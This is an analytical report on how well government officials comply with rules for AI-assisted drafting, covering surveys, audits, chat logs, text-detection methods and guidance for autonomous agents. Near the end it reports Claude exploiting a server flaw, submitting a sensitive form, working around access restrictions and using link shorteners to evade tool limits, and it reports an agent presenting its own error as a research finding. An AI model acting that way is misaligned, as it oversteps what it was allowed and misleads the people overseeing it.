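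### Do records staff have a say?

Rules on keeping prompts and drafts work best if records managers are involved when a department introduces an AI assistant. They can then ask how long the software keeps chats and whether staff can export them. The National Archives of Australia asked agencies about such involvement in its online Check-up survey from September to December 2025. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* gives the results for 175 agencies: 87% used AI, and 62% consulted their information management teams when integrating it into business processes or decisions.

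If both percentages refer to all 175 agencies, at least 44 were using AI without that advice. The number could be higher, because some agencies may have consulted their records staff before adopting any AI. The question is also loose enough that an agency might have counted one email to the records manager as consultation.

Agencies in the survey rated how well they manage information on a five-point scale, and their lowest score, 3.28, was for deciding what to keep and what to destroy. Sorting chat logs under the archives' AI guidance requires the same kind of decision. The digital material agencies held more than doubled in a year, to just over a million terabytes.

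Agencies complete the Check-up themselves, and auditors who examine their records can reach a different conclusion. ANAO found that the Tax Office kept poor records of planning, risk management and key decisions about AI. The office's internal auditors reported in March 2022 that they had given advice on governing AI and identified gaps, but the Tax Office could not find that advice when ANAO asked for it.

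The archives did not run the survey in 2026, so its next results will be the first to show whether Australia's stricter AI policy of December 2025 has affected records work.

### Would any of this catch a bad briefing note?

Suppose an auditor visited the housing department that produced the rent-subsidy note and used the same measures as these studies.

| What the studies count | Example | What it would show about the note |
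|---|---|---|
| Policies | Five of 10 New South Wales agencies had their own | Whether the drafter had a departmental rule to follow |
| Registers | All 10 had one; four included the AI they had assessed | Whether the assistant was on a list |
| Training | 3% of Ontario staff had taken the course | How likely it is that the drafter had taken one |
| Monitoring | Six breaches at the Tax Office, all self-reported | Whether anyone would have noticed an unapproved tool |
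| Transparency statements | 14 of 110 did not mention human oversight | Whether the department had told the public about its checks |
| Consulting records staff | 62% of Australian agencies | Whether anyone had planned for keeping prompts |

A department that did well on every line could still send the minister a note with an invented study, and one that did badly could have a conscientious drafter who read all three studies. FedScoop's search for American agencies' compliance plans had the same limitation, since it showed only whether a document was online.

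Auditors have good reasons to start with systems. They can easily check whether a policy exists, and one audit of a system covers thousands of documents. Weak systems are also a warning sign, because errors and misuse can go on for longer if nobody reads the dashboard. But none of these studies tested the assumption that a good register leads to accurate footnotes.

Ontario came closest to testing the text that AI produces. When buying software that drafts medical notes, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and clinicians compared the resulting notes with what the doctor and patient had said. Of the 20 systems it approved, nine produced notes with invented details, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental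 health in at least one test. Supply Ontario did not watch the vendors produce the notes, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best version. The software may therefore be less accurate than these results suggest.

The test worked because the clinicians knew what the correct note should contain. A briefing note can be checked in a similar way against the studies it cites. An audit office, or the department itself, could check the references in 50 random notes. The audit office could also ask each drafter whether AI had helped and look in the file for the prompt. It would have to sample from all notes, because a sample of notes labelled as AI-assisted would miss every official who had not disclosed using AI. Unlike a journalist, it would have the legal power to see internal papers.

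The work would not be cheap. ANAO spent about A$893,000 on its Tax Office audit, which did not check individual documents, and it was still building the skills to test AI tools directly. Checking the sources cited in 50 notes would be simpler. It would take 50 hours if each note cited three studies and each check took 20 minutes.

The Ontario auditors also recommended that the medical software make users confirm that they have reviewed each note, which would leave a record. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether vendors could do this. A drafting assistant could require the same confirmation before an official exported the paragraph on the three studies. People would certainly click "yes" without looking, but an auditor could still compare the number of confirmations with the number of false citations that got through.

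## Do individual officials follow the rules?

Staff can draft letters in a chatbot on their phones even when their department has a policy, a register and a training course. Evidence from surveys, interviews, released chat logs and statistical analysis of published text leaves little doubt that many officials write with AI and that some of them break rules when they do, but it gives no reliable figure for how often.

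### What officials report in surveys

Many of the surveys come from organisations with an interest in the answer. Thomson Reuters sells AI products to government lawyers and investigators, KPMG (2025) advises governments on adopting AI, and Google sponsored Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026). New Zealand's Public Service Association, a union, surveyed its own members, and the NZ Herald reported the results. The largest academic survey is by Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*

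| Survey | Who answered | Result closest to compliance | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esnaashari and colleagues | 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries, March 2025 | In the UK, 55% had used generative AI at work and 36% said their organisation had adopted AI | Many respondents were teachers or health workers |
| Thomson Reuters | Professionals in several industries, 2026 | About 27% of those in government admitted using tools their organisation had not sanctioned | People may not admit it |
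| KPMG | Canadian public servants, 2025 | Half of those who used AI relied on publicly available tools | Canada permits public tools for some work |
| Public First | 3,335 public servants in ten countries, late 2025 | Among keen AI users with poor access to tools, 64% used personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing | Covers only this subgroup |
| Public Service Association | 900 union members | 58% said nobody had told them what they must not upload to public tools | The union wants employers to provide more training |

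The Thomson Reuters question is the most direct, and its 27% is probably an underestimate if officials were reluctant to admit breaking the rules. Esnaashari and colleagues found a much wider gap between personal use and organisational adoption, especially in the EU countries, where 65% had used generative AI but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. But this gap does not measure rule-breaking, because an employer can allow staff to use public tools without adopting any tool itself, as Australian agencies may.

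Public First's 70% is the only figure in the table about hiding AI use from a manager, and it is easy to misread as covering all public servants. It is also somewhat circular. Public First scored workplaces partly on whether staff used workplace tools instead of personal accounts, so low-scoring workplaces would be expected to have many personal logins.

Only 8% of the British respondents to the academic survey had heard of the *Generative AI Framework for HMG*, but only 21% of those surveyed there worked in central government, and the Playbook had replaced the Framework a month before the survey. Among US respondents, 9% said they knew the same British document. Some people evidently tick boxes for guidelines they have never seen, so real awareness in Britain may be even lower than 8%. The survey did not cover the employer's own policy, which is usually the one that matters to a drafter,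 although 65% of British respondents thought there was too little guidance on using AI.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Public First's *Methodology* describes paid online panels with about 300 people per country. People who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with chatbots than their colleagues. A Hoover Institution survey found that one in four civil servants used generative AI for work, while the regional figures in the Prolific sample ran from 55% to 84%. Different dates and questions could explain some of that difference, but all of these percentages are rough estimates.

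### Secret use in British councils

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists between June and August 2025 about AI in British local government, focusing on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Participants described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and "unsafely", and putting sensitive internal case notes into it. One described practitioners pasting data about children into general-purpose tools.

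The British guidance described in earlier sections mainly addresses central government, and council staff are not civil servants. But data protection law applies to councils too, and pasting an identifiable child's case notes into a consumer chatbot would be very hard to justify under that law.

One participant also said of council traffic to ChatGPT that "the increase is significantly over a thousand users a month." This could mean that more than a thousand people used the site each month or that the number of users grew by that much. Like Ontario's network data, the figure covers visits, not what people typed.

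The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and then through those people's contacts, which is a sensible way to reach people who know the subject but can't show how common a practice is. Most of the published remarks about secret use are also about other people's behaviour. At least one statistic in the interviews looks garbled. Two participants reportedly said that 95% of local staff use AI, the same figure the Local Government Association gives for the share of *councils* using or exploring generative AI.

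The most useful account is of a social worker who had Copilot summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant who told the story thought that the person concerned might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. The error came to light because the social worker followed the rules and checked. A colleague who approved the summary unread would not have known there was an error to report.

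### What the chat logs show

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory or honesty as interviews do. Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, used public records law to request two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington state. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest and most fully, with thousands of pages.

Sanford (2025) reports in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that city staff used ChatGPT for mayoral letters, speeches, press releases, policy documents, grant applications and replies to residents. When a Bellingham resident complained that nobody had ploughed her street, a staff member pasted her email into ChatGPT, asked for a reply and added four words to the result. An Everett employee used ChatGPT for large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money.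 The employee also generated more than 20 letters of support for other people and organisations to sign, and almost all of the 23 letters in the final application matched the chatbot's text.

None of the records Sanford reviewed included a disclosure of AI use. Whether this broke a rule depends on the city. In July 2024, Everett's IT department told staff to label AI material "released to external audiences for the purpose of public policy decision making". In spring 2025 the mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter asking him to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt, and it had no label. Because it asked a legislator to support a bill, the letter fits the wording of Everett's rule fairly well. Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her that AI wrote it, so she may not have known when she signed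 it.

Bellingham had no formal AI policy at the time, so its unlabelled letters broke no city rule. Washington's interim state guidelines called for a label giving the model, the exact prompt and the human reviewer's name, but the state had written them for its own employees. An IT employee later used ChatGPT to help draft Bellingham's policy. Sanford (2025) reported in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that seven of the policy's ten guiding principles appear to copy parts of the chatbot's answers.

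The logs contain more encouraging evidence about checking. Staff caught invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, a nonexistent state law and a reference to a nonexistent document. When ChatGPT described 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as expressing worry about rapid growth, the employee replied that they mostly supported more housing. Everett's council later approved plan updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version.

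Sanford concluded that staff had corrected most of the errors. That may be true, but errors are easiest to find in a log when the user complains about them, so the logs probably make the correction rate look higher than it is.

Staff also broke secrecy rules. Records officers had to black out parts of some conversations because employees had typed in confidential material, including details of an open police investigation and computer code that Bellingham used to track homeless encampments. Other conversations contained sensitive personal information that did not meet the legal threshold for redaction.

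The logs also have gaps. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT without logging in, so it had saved none of her conversations. Several logs end with the employee asking how to export a ChatGPT history, which suggests that staff gathered their own records and could have left some out. Seattle's logs show unapproved use more clearly. Some staff had tried ChatGPT for emails, presentations and grant applications, although the city does not authorise them to use it, according to OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (2026). Logs can also expose individual misconduct. Sanford's reporting on a Bellingham employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one vendor for a city contract led to an investigation, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*.

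### Estimating AI use from word counts

Researchers without logs of AI use can look for traces of it in published text, because language models use some words more often than people do. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the United Nations' press material AI had written or substantially changed.

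1. Collect documents from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, and count how often each word appears.
2. Have a language model reduce such documents to bullet points and expand the points into full text again. The topics stay the same but the wording becomes the model's.
3. Count the words in the model's versions.
4. Take new documents and find the mixture of human and model text that best reproduces their word counts.

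A simpler version of the calculation uses one word. Suppose that a share *h* of human-written documents contains the word, that a share *m* of AI-assisted documents contains it, and that AI helped with a share *β* of all new documents. The share of new documents containing the word is then

q = (1 − β)h + βm

and rearranging gives

β = (q − h) / (m − h).

Nobody knows *m* exactly, but it cannot be more than 1, so *β* must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h).

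*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applies this to the word "these", which appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts studied in December 2025, compared with an expected 33% for human authors. The lower limit on the share of AI-assisted abstracts is therefore 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Using many marker words together can raise this limit, because AI-assisted text that lacks one of them may well contain another.

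The estimate works for a large collection because individual habits average out. Some people use the word "these" often and others avoid it, but in ten thousand documents a jump from 33% to 50% is far too big to be chance. The method assumes that human writing has not changed for some other reason. People may pick up phrases from the AI text they read, for example, which would make the estimate too high.

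The same count is nearly useless for judging a single document. If AI had helped with 25% of the abstracts and every one of those contained "these", about half of the abstracts containing the word would still be entirely human work, so an accusation based on the word would be wrong about half the time.

Classifiers that weigh thousands of words and word pairs do much better, but they still make mistakes. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained one on British and Swedish parliamentary documents. In tests, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the British paragraphs that people had written. If the rent-subsidy note had 30 paragraphs, all written by a person, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 85% (1 − 0.938³⁰). With a stricter threshold, the classifier still flagged at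 least one paragraph in 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, a department that used it to discipline staff would wrongly accuse the drafters of about 24 in every thousand notes written without AI.

### What text analysis has found in official documents

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 13.7% of the text in press releases from UN country teams by the third quarter of 2024. When they tested their method on mixtures of UN press release text with a known AI share, it consistently overestimated that share by about three percentage points. A true share of 10% came out as 13.1%, so the real figure may be nearer 11%. However, the method also misses AI text that people have heavily edited, which lowers the estimate.

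The British documents that Suvanto and colleagues studied are closer to the rent-subsidy note. They are written statements to Parliament, which civil servants usually draft for ministers. The classifier flagged 0.13% of whole statements in 2021 and 2.1% in the first four months of 2026. The 2026 figure amounts to only about five statements, assuming the usual pace of publication. The share of statements with at least one paragraph flagged as AI-written rose more, from 2.4% to 15.5%. Swedish motions, which members of parliament submit, also showed a steady increase.

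The researchers then searched the texts for words such as "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", and found no disclosure in either country. They called this "an egregious violation" of guidelines, while acknowledging that none of the guidelines are binding. That charge is too strong for the British statements, because the British advice on signposting applies when AI has "created" content, and a classifier cannot reliably distinguish a statement that AI wrote from one that AI polished. A drafter may also have told the minister's office about using AI, which the published text would not show.

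Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 American and Chinese documents through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector whose maker helped pay for the study. By early 2026, Pangram flagged an average of 10% of the text in each article in the U.S. Army journal *Military Review*, but it found no sign of AI in Federal Register documents that mention the technology (the Federal Register is where U.S. agencies publish regulations). The sample provides little evidence about the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini, because it covered only documents about AI and ended in April 2026, three months after the plan became public.

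Punctuation gives a similar signal. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the share of press releases from members of Congress containing at least one unspaced long dash rose from about 13% to 24.8%. Applying the formula for "these" to those figures suggests that AI helped with at least 14% of the releases, assuming nothing else changed how press offices use dashes. The paper warns against using the dash to judge the authorship of any single release.

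None of these methods can show whether anyone followed the rules. An official who used an approved assistant, told their manager and opened every source can produce the same text as one who did none of these things. The methods also cover only published text, which excludes the briefing notes that ministers read in private.

### How often do officials disclose and check?

No published study appears to have measured how often officials make required disclosures or carry out required checks. For disclosure, the reporting on Everett comes closest. It identified several documents that arguably should have been labeled, but nobody counted all the documents the rule covered, so the percentage is unknown. For checking, the logs contain corrections but not the total number of errors, so the share that officials caught is also unknown. Surveys could ask officials whether they opened the sources for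 their last AI-assisted document, though many who hadn't would presumably say yes.

### Why officials might not comply

The best-supported explanation is that officials don't know the rules or can't tell where they apply. Participants in the British interviews complained about policies full of jargon, and one said the council's policy was "buried somewhere". In Everett, communications manager Simone Tarver distinguished text that AI produces "out of thin air" from text that AI helps to improve, then asked, "Where is that line?" The city's planned policy would recommend citing AI for anything beyond "mere language refinement". This is clearer, but drafters would still have to decide what counts as refinement.

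Some officials disagree with labelling. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, argued that employees who review a chatbot's text take responsibility for it and so have nothing to disclose. Lund thought labels would become unnecessary because AI was becoming so common. Both positions are reasonable, and several governments have adopted versions of the first. But in a city that requires labels, a more clearly worded rule would not persuade officials who think the requirement is pointless.

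The lack of an approved tool explains some unapproved use. Lyu and colleagues heard that slow official provision pushes staff towards risky workarounds, and one of their participants named inertia as the biggest risk. But supplying a tool is not enough to stop unapproved use. Ontario's staff still did most of their prompting on unapproved sites after the province gave everyone Copilot Chat, and Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* warns that unapproved use continues where agencies provide authorised tools. Staff may prefer the chatbot they use at home, or may not know an official one exists.

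Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but most of the evidence for it concerns why people use AI at all. Franklin said that staff cuts had made Everett's communications team the first to embrace the tools. Time pressure does not explain the missing labels, because a label takes seconds to add. It could well explain poor checking, since opening three studies takes time, but none of these surveys asked officials whether a deadline had made them skip the checks.

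Fear of blame is the explanation with the weakest support. Lyu and colleagues link hidden use to anxiety about job losses and to risk-averse institutions, but they did not test this, and the people who used the word "secretly" were describing others. The mayors of Everett and Bellingham both encouraged staff to use AI, and their documents still had no labels, so fear of punishment is a poor explanation there. It may matter more where the rules ban AI use, since freelancers were more likely to hide their use under a ban.

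## Do the rules anticipate AI agents that draft on their own?

Most drafting rules are written for an official who types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person prompting each one. A team of agents can write a briefing note and email it to colleagues before anyone has read it. Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents, but most of it concerns how to build and supervise them.

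### How drafting by an agent differs

An agent usually runs on the same kind of language model as a drafting assistant. The difference is mainly in the software around the model, which gives it a goal and tools such as web search, a document store and an email account. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until it produces a final answer or reaches a preset limit.

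Several agents can share a job. The DTA lists typical roles, including a planner that breaks a goal into steps, a researcher that finds and summarises information, an executor that acts through approved tools, and a supervisor that pauses the work when a step needs approval. One agent's output becomes the next agent's prompt, so a single instruction from a person may lead to dozens of instructions between agents.

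Commercial products can already do much of this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's model can research a topic online, draft summaries in the user's email or document editor, fill in online forms, and update customer records.

Suppose the official in the housing department gives an approved team of AI agents one instruction at six in the evening: prepare a five-page note to the minister on rent subsidies, cite the research, and get comments from finance and legal.

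1. A planner splits the job into research, writing, checking and circulation.
2. A researcher searches for evidence, picks three studies and summarises each one.
3. A writer drafts the note from the summaries.
4. A checker compares the note with the summaries and sends back corrections.
5. An executor saves the note in the records system and, at three in the morning, emails it to finance and legal from the official's account.

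The official arrives at nine and finds the first comments waiting.

Now suppose the researcher misread one study and recorded that landlords absorbed 13% of a subsidy, when the study found 31%. The writer never opens the study, so it copies the wrong figure. The checker passes the note because it matches the summary. The error survives even though the writer and the checker both did their jobs correctly. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) warns that one agent can make a mistake that others "copy or accept without question", which it calls conformity bias.

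### What governments have published about agents

Australia's federal government, New South Wales, the UK and Singapore all have guidance on agents. The most formal text is the DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The DTA (2026) announced it on 4 June 2026, describing a shift from tools that generate content to systems that plan, reason and act with minimal human involvement. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) covers agents in *AI Insights*, a page it updated in March 2026.

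Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and had released version 1.5 by May. That month, eGov AU's blog post *Singapore’s agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026) recommended it to Australian agencies.

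| Guidance | Does it cover drafting? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, addendum (DTA) | Only indirectly; it is about building and running agent systems | Australian Government agencies that use agents, which the DTA expects to apply it |
| New South Wales, guide (Digital NSW) | Yes, but as a task for chat assistants | Nobody; agencies can draw on it for their own policies |
| UK, *AI Insights* | It names drafting as a use, then deals with approving the agent | Nobody directly; procedures vary by team and department |
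| Singapore, version 1.5 | Its examples are coding, customer service and workflow automation | Nobody; it is voluntary for organisations that deploy agents |

The Australian addendum comes closest to a binding rule. Under its first statement, the DTA writes that agencies "must" make a person accountable for decisions that result from an agent system, keep effective human oversight and explain how the system reaches decisions. These duties fall on the agency, so an official learns little from them about how to handle a particular note. They are also weaker than "must" suggests, because the DTA calls the whole addendum "best practice guidance" and sets no penalty for failing to meet them.

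For oversight, agencies must choose either a human in the loop, who approves each key step, or a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. The DTA's background chapter also describes a human-out-of-the-loop mode, which relies on periodic audits and on sampling after the event, but the criterion does not offer agencies that option.

On a strict reading, the overnight note breaks this rule, because the DTA describes on-the-loop oversight as real-time supervision and the official is asleep while the agents work. The department could comply by having someone watch the agents at night or by making the executor wait for approval. But the DTA's examples of actions that need advance approval are payments, entitlements and mass notifications, and an email to two colleagues is not obviously comparable.

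The New South Wales guide is more useful on drafting because it compares chat assistants with autonomous agents. An assistant drafts, and a person accepts or edits the result. An agent plans and completes goals that take several steps. Approval checkpoints are optional, and an owner monitors the agent for anomalies. Digital NSW lists the main risk of an assistant as wrong answers if nobody checks them, and the main risk of an agent as wrong actions or unexpected costs. An agent that drafts can also produce wrong answers, with looser oversight than an assistant has.

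The guide also has a screening checklist of ten features that favour using an agent. The rent-subsidy note clearly has some of them, such as unstructured input and a series of decisions that each depend on the last, but it lacks others, including real-time data and measurable targets. Digital NSW suggests considering a chatbot or simpler automation for tasks with few of these features, so a department that followed the checklist might not use an agent for a single note. It would have a better case for using agents across the hundreds of notes it sends each year, because high volume is also on the list.

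Of the four texts, only the British page names drafting documents as work for such tools. DSIT is mainly concerned about staff who build their own agents in office software. It wants a manager to approve each agent in writing before anyone switches it on, the agent to be listed in an internal inventory, and staff to start with "simple, measurable and predictable tasks". Advice to a minister hardly fits that description. The manager approves the agent once and does not have to approve each document it writes.

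DSIT's one suggestion about circulation is that a department may be justified in forbidding agents to send automatically generated reports to a group email address, because the user cannot know who is on the list. Such a rule would be meant to protect confidentiality, so it would not stop an agent from sending an inaccurate note to two named colleagues.

Singapore's framework offers a way to judge how much control an agent needs. According to eGov AU, IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. The agents that prepare the note would have a small action-space if they could only read approved sources and save a draft. Giving them the official's email account would make it much larger, even if they wrote the same note.

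This guidance raises the question of who answers for an error. The DTA tells agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's behaviour, even when the agent makes decisions on its own over several steps. Digital NSW wants each agent to have a named owner and suggests a default limit of three to five agents per owner, which the team of agents that wrote this note would reach. If the minister quotes the 13%, the owner, who answers for the agent, and the official, who answers for the note, could each reasonably hold the other responsible unless the department has decided beforehand who is.

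### Testing the drafting rules on the overnight note

The table applies rules from earlier sections to the note as it stood at three in the morning, when the executor sent it out.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: Australia's Department of Finance, if no subject matter expert has reviewed the content | Still works | Nobody had reviewed it |
| Disclosure: UK Playbook, if AI "created" the content | Still works | It plainly did, though the rule is only a recommendation |
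| Disclosure: Canada, tell the manager and mark the final product | Ambiguous | A manager copied into the email would get the note before the official could say anything |
| Checking: US Department of the Interior, human review of output in official documents | Still works | The note breaks the rule, because deliberative papers count as official |
| Checking: Canada, no fact-checking with AI | Still works | The checker agent does not count |
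| Checking: Australia's Attorney-General's Department, verify independently | Ambiguous | A second agent might seem independent |
| Checking: Department of Finance, get a second opinion if something seems off | Fails | No person was there to notice |
| Records: National Archives of Australia, mark unreviewed AI text in the metadata | Still works | The executor filed text that nobody had read |
| Records: U.S. Army, keep all interactions and revisions | Probably works | The system captures the text whoever prompted it |
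| Records: NARA, judge material by how the agency uses it | Ambiguous | The memo does not deal with prompts that agents write to each other |
| Records: New Zealand, keep documentation of staff review | Fails | There was no review to document |

The disclosure rules work better for the overnight version of the note than for the ordinary one, where Finance's list of exemptions conflicted with its list of duties. Most of that conflict disappears because the exemption for routine drafting depends on a staff member's approval. The exemption for text marked "draft" is still a problem, because an agent can put that word on everything it sends.

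It is less clear who should make the disclosure. The rules tell staff to disclose, but the email left the official's account while the official was at home, and finance and legal would naturally assume that a colleague had written it. The department could set the software to add a disclosure line to every document and message an agent sends. Digital NSW similarly recommends that agent owners tell people when they are dealing with an agent and watermark generated content where possible.

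Software would probably disclose AI use more reliably than staff, since none of the city records Sanford reviewed in Washington state included a disclosure. A useful disclosure would state that AI agents wrote the note and that no person had yet read it. The official would have to change the disclosure after checking the note, or readers would soon learn to ignore such statements.

#### Does a checking agent count as a check?

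Several of the checking rules require a person to do the check, so an agent cannot satisfy them. Wording such as "independently" and "validate" is less clear, because a manager could sincerely believe that a separate agent, perhaps running on another company's model, provides an independent check.

There is some evidence that a check by a second model would be less independent than it looks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* reports on agents that had to apply company policies. When models from two different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells testing and data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in the finding. The figure also covers only tasks that both models failed, so it does not show that a second model would miss most errors.

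A checking agent can still be useful. The checker in the example failed mainly because it compared the note with another agent's summary. If the department had told it to open each study and compare the figures, it could well have caught the 13%. It could also search for the cited titles, which would have exposed most of the invented references in the published cases. But the official who takes over the note in the morning needs to know what the agent compared, and can't learn that from a message saying the note "passed verification".

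The official can also carry out the required checks at nine o'clock. That protects the minister, but finance and legal may already have costed an option based on the wrong figure. The rules mostly require checking before use or publication, and they rarely specify whether sending a paper to colleagues for comment counts as use. Australia's guidance on public tools comes closest to covering this case, because it makes staff responsible for content they "create, share or use". But it would not apply to an approved tool, and it leaves open whether the official "shared" a note that an agent sent.

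The problem gets worse as agents write more. An agent team could write ten such notes in a night, and checking the references alone would take ten hours at 20 minutes a study.

#### What the agents type

Rules on secrecy address what staff enter into a tool, but in the overnight version the researcher agent writes its own searches. If the official's instruction mentions a possible cut to rent subsidies, the agent might ask a public search engine about the effects of halving them. Under the British test from 2023, that query would reveal the government's intentions, even though no official typed it and nobody had a chance to stop it.

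Limiting an agent's tools helps far more here than training staff, which does little. eGov AU reports that IMDA recommends restricting which tools an agent can call and giving it read-only access where the risk is higher. A housing department could let its research agent search a licensed database of journal articles but block the open web. The agent would then find fewer studies, and somebody might have to add the newest ones by hand.

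#### What is left by morning

The US archives memo applies the law to "existing" uses of AI. NARA lists five common ones: asking research questions, summarising documents, preparing a first draft, summarising meetings and revising a document. In each, a user prompts or directs the tool. The memo therefore covers the official's instruction at six o'clock, but it has no category for the planner agent's instructions to the researcher agent. NARA partly anticipated this gap, writing that it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

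Its general tests can be extended to agents, with some odd results. A record must be something the agency "made" or received, and NARA explains that agencies, their employees and their contractors make records. An agent is none of these, but the agency runs it, so the agency presumably made the note. Circulation to other employees also helps make a document a record. When the writer agent passes a draft to the checker, no employee has received it, so it may be only an uncirculated preliminary draft, which the memo treats as a non-record.

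If the drafts and messages between agents are records, they are probably intermediary ones, needed only until the final note exists. The note existed by three in the morning, so the agency could lawfully have deleted the drafts and messages before the official arrived, and the official could not have reconstructed them from memory.

The Australian archives comes closer to anticipating agents. It describes generative AI technologies as "autonomous agents" that can interact with their environment and perform tasks on behalf of people or other systems. It tells agencies to adopt policies requiring a human user to review all generative AI output, although it expects staff to file more and more AI text with little or no review. Its other rule, the metadata mark, seems to be meant for text that staff file without proper review.

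This means the Australian rules work fairly well for the overnight note. The executor can mark it as AI-generated and unconfirmed when filing it. The department would probably have to keep the agents' output because the note is advice to a minister. The archives asks for an especially clear link to the prompts when a final document had little or no human input. If the department cannot capture the prompts, it should at least list the input sources in the metadata.

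The DTA's addendum adds that agencies "should" capture the information they need for record-keeping, including prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. The wording does not require them to keep every prompt, since the archives' rules still determine what an agency needs. But someone has to decide what to keep before the agents start because, according to the DTA, the system clears an agent's working state when the task ends. That state can include the agent's instructions, prompts and results.

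Agents could also leave better evidence than people do. An agent requests each web page or file through its software, so a log can show whether and when it opened the study and which pages it retrieved. Human drafters normally leave no such record. Digital NSW asks agencies to make sure they can export an agent's inputs, actions and outputs with timestamps, which is essential if someone challenges the result. In the example, the log would show that the researcher had opened the study, and an investigator could find the error in minutes by comparing the page with the summary.

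The DTA also suggests recording the reasoning a model writes out while it works. This record deserves less trust, because that reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

### How reliable are agents at this kind of work?

Nobody appears to have published a test of agents writing ministerial briefings. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on tasks from its staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work.

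In the previous round, in October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), this meant that they met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, and the same work from a human would have been rejected or sent back. That round had 11 tasks, and one kind was drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is probably the closest to a briefing note.

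The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A similar error would be dangerous in a policy paper. An agent that could not open half the studies on rent subsidies might report to the minister that the evidence was thin.

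Epoch's staff probably set a higher standard than a housing department would for a routine paper, and a handful of tasks from one research group cannot represent government work. The results are also improving quickly. In February an Epoch researcher tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them. By October Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

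Agents also have to follow an organisation's rules while they work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but a department may not control it if its software supplier replaces the model behind the agent.

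Invented evidence has become rare in the best models. The consultancy Signal65 gave models documents and asked them questions whose answers were not in those documents. Claude Fable 5.1 made up an answer 0.7% of the time, Opus 5 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. If an agent team faced ten such questions while researching the note, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invention would be about 7% with Fable 5.1 (1 − 0.993¹⁰) and about 66% with GPT-5.6 Sol (1 − 0.897¹⁰). These are the chances before any checking. An invention could be a trivial detail or one of the three studies.

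#### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent with web access can also do damage while researching. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that, during testing and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for opening web pages.

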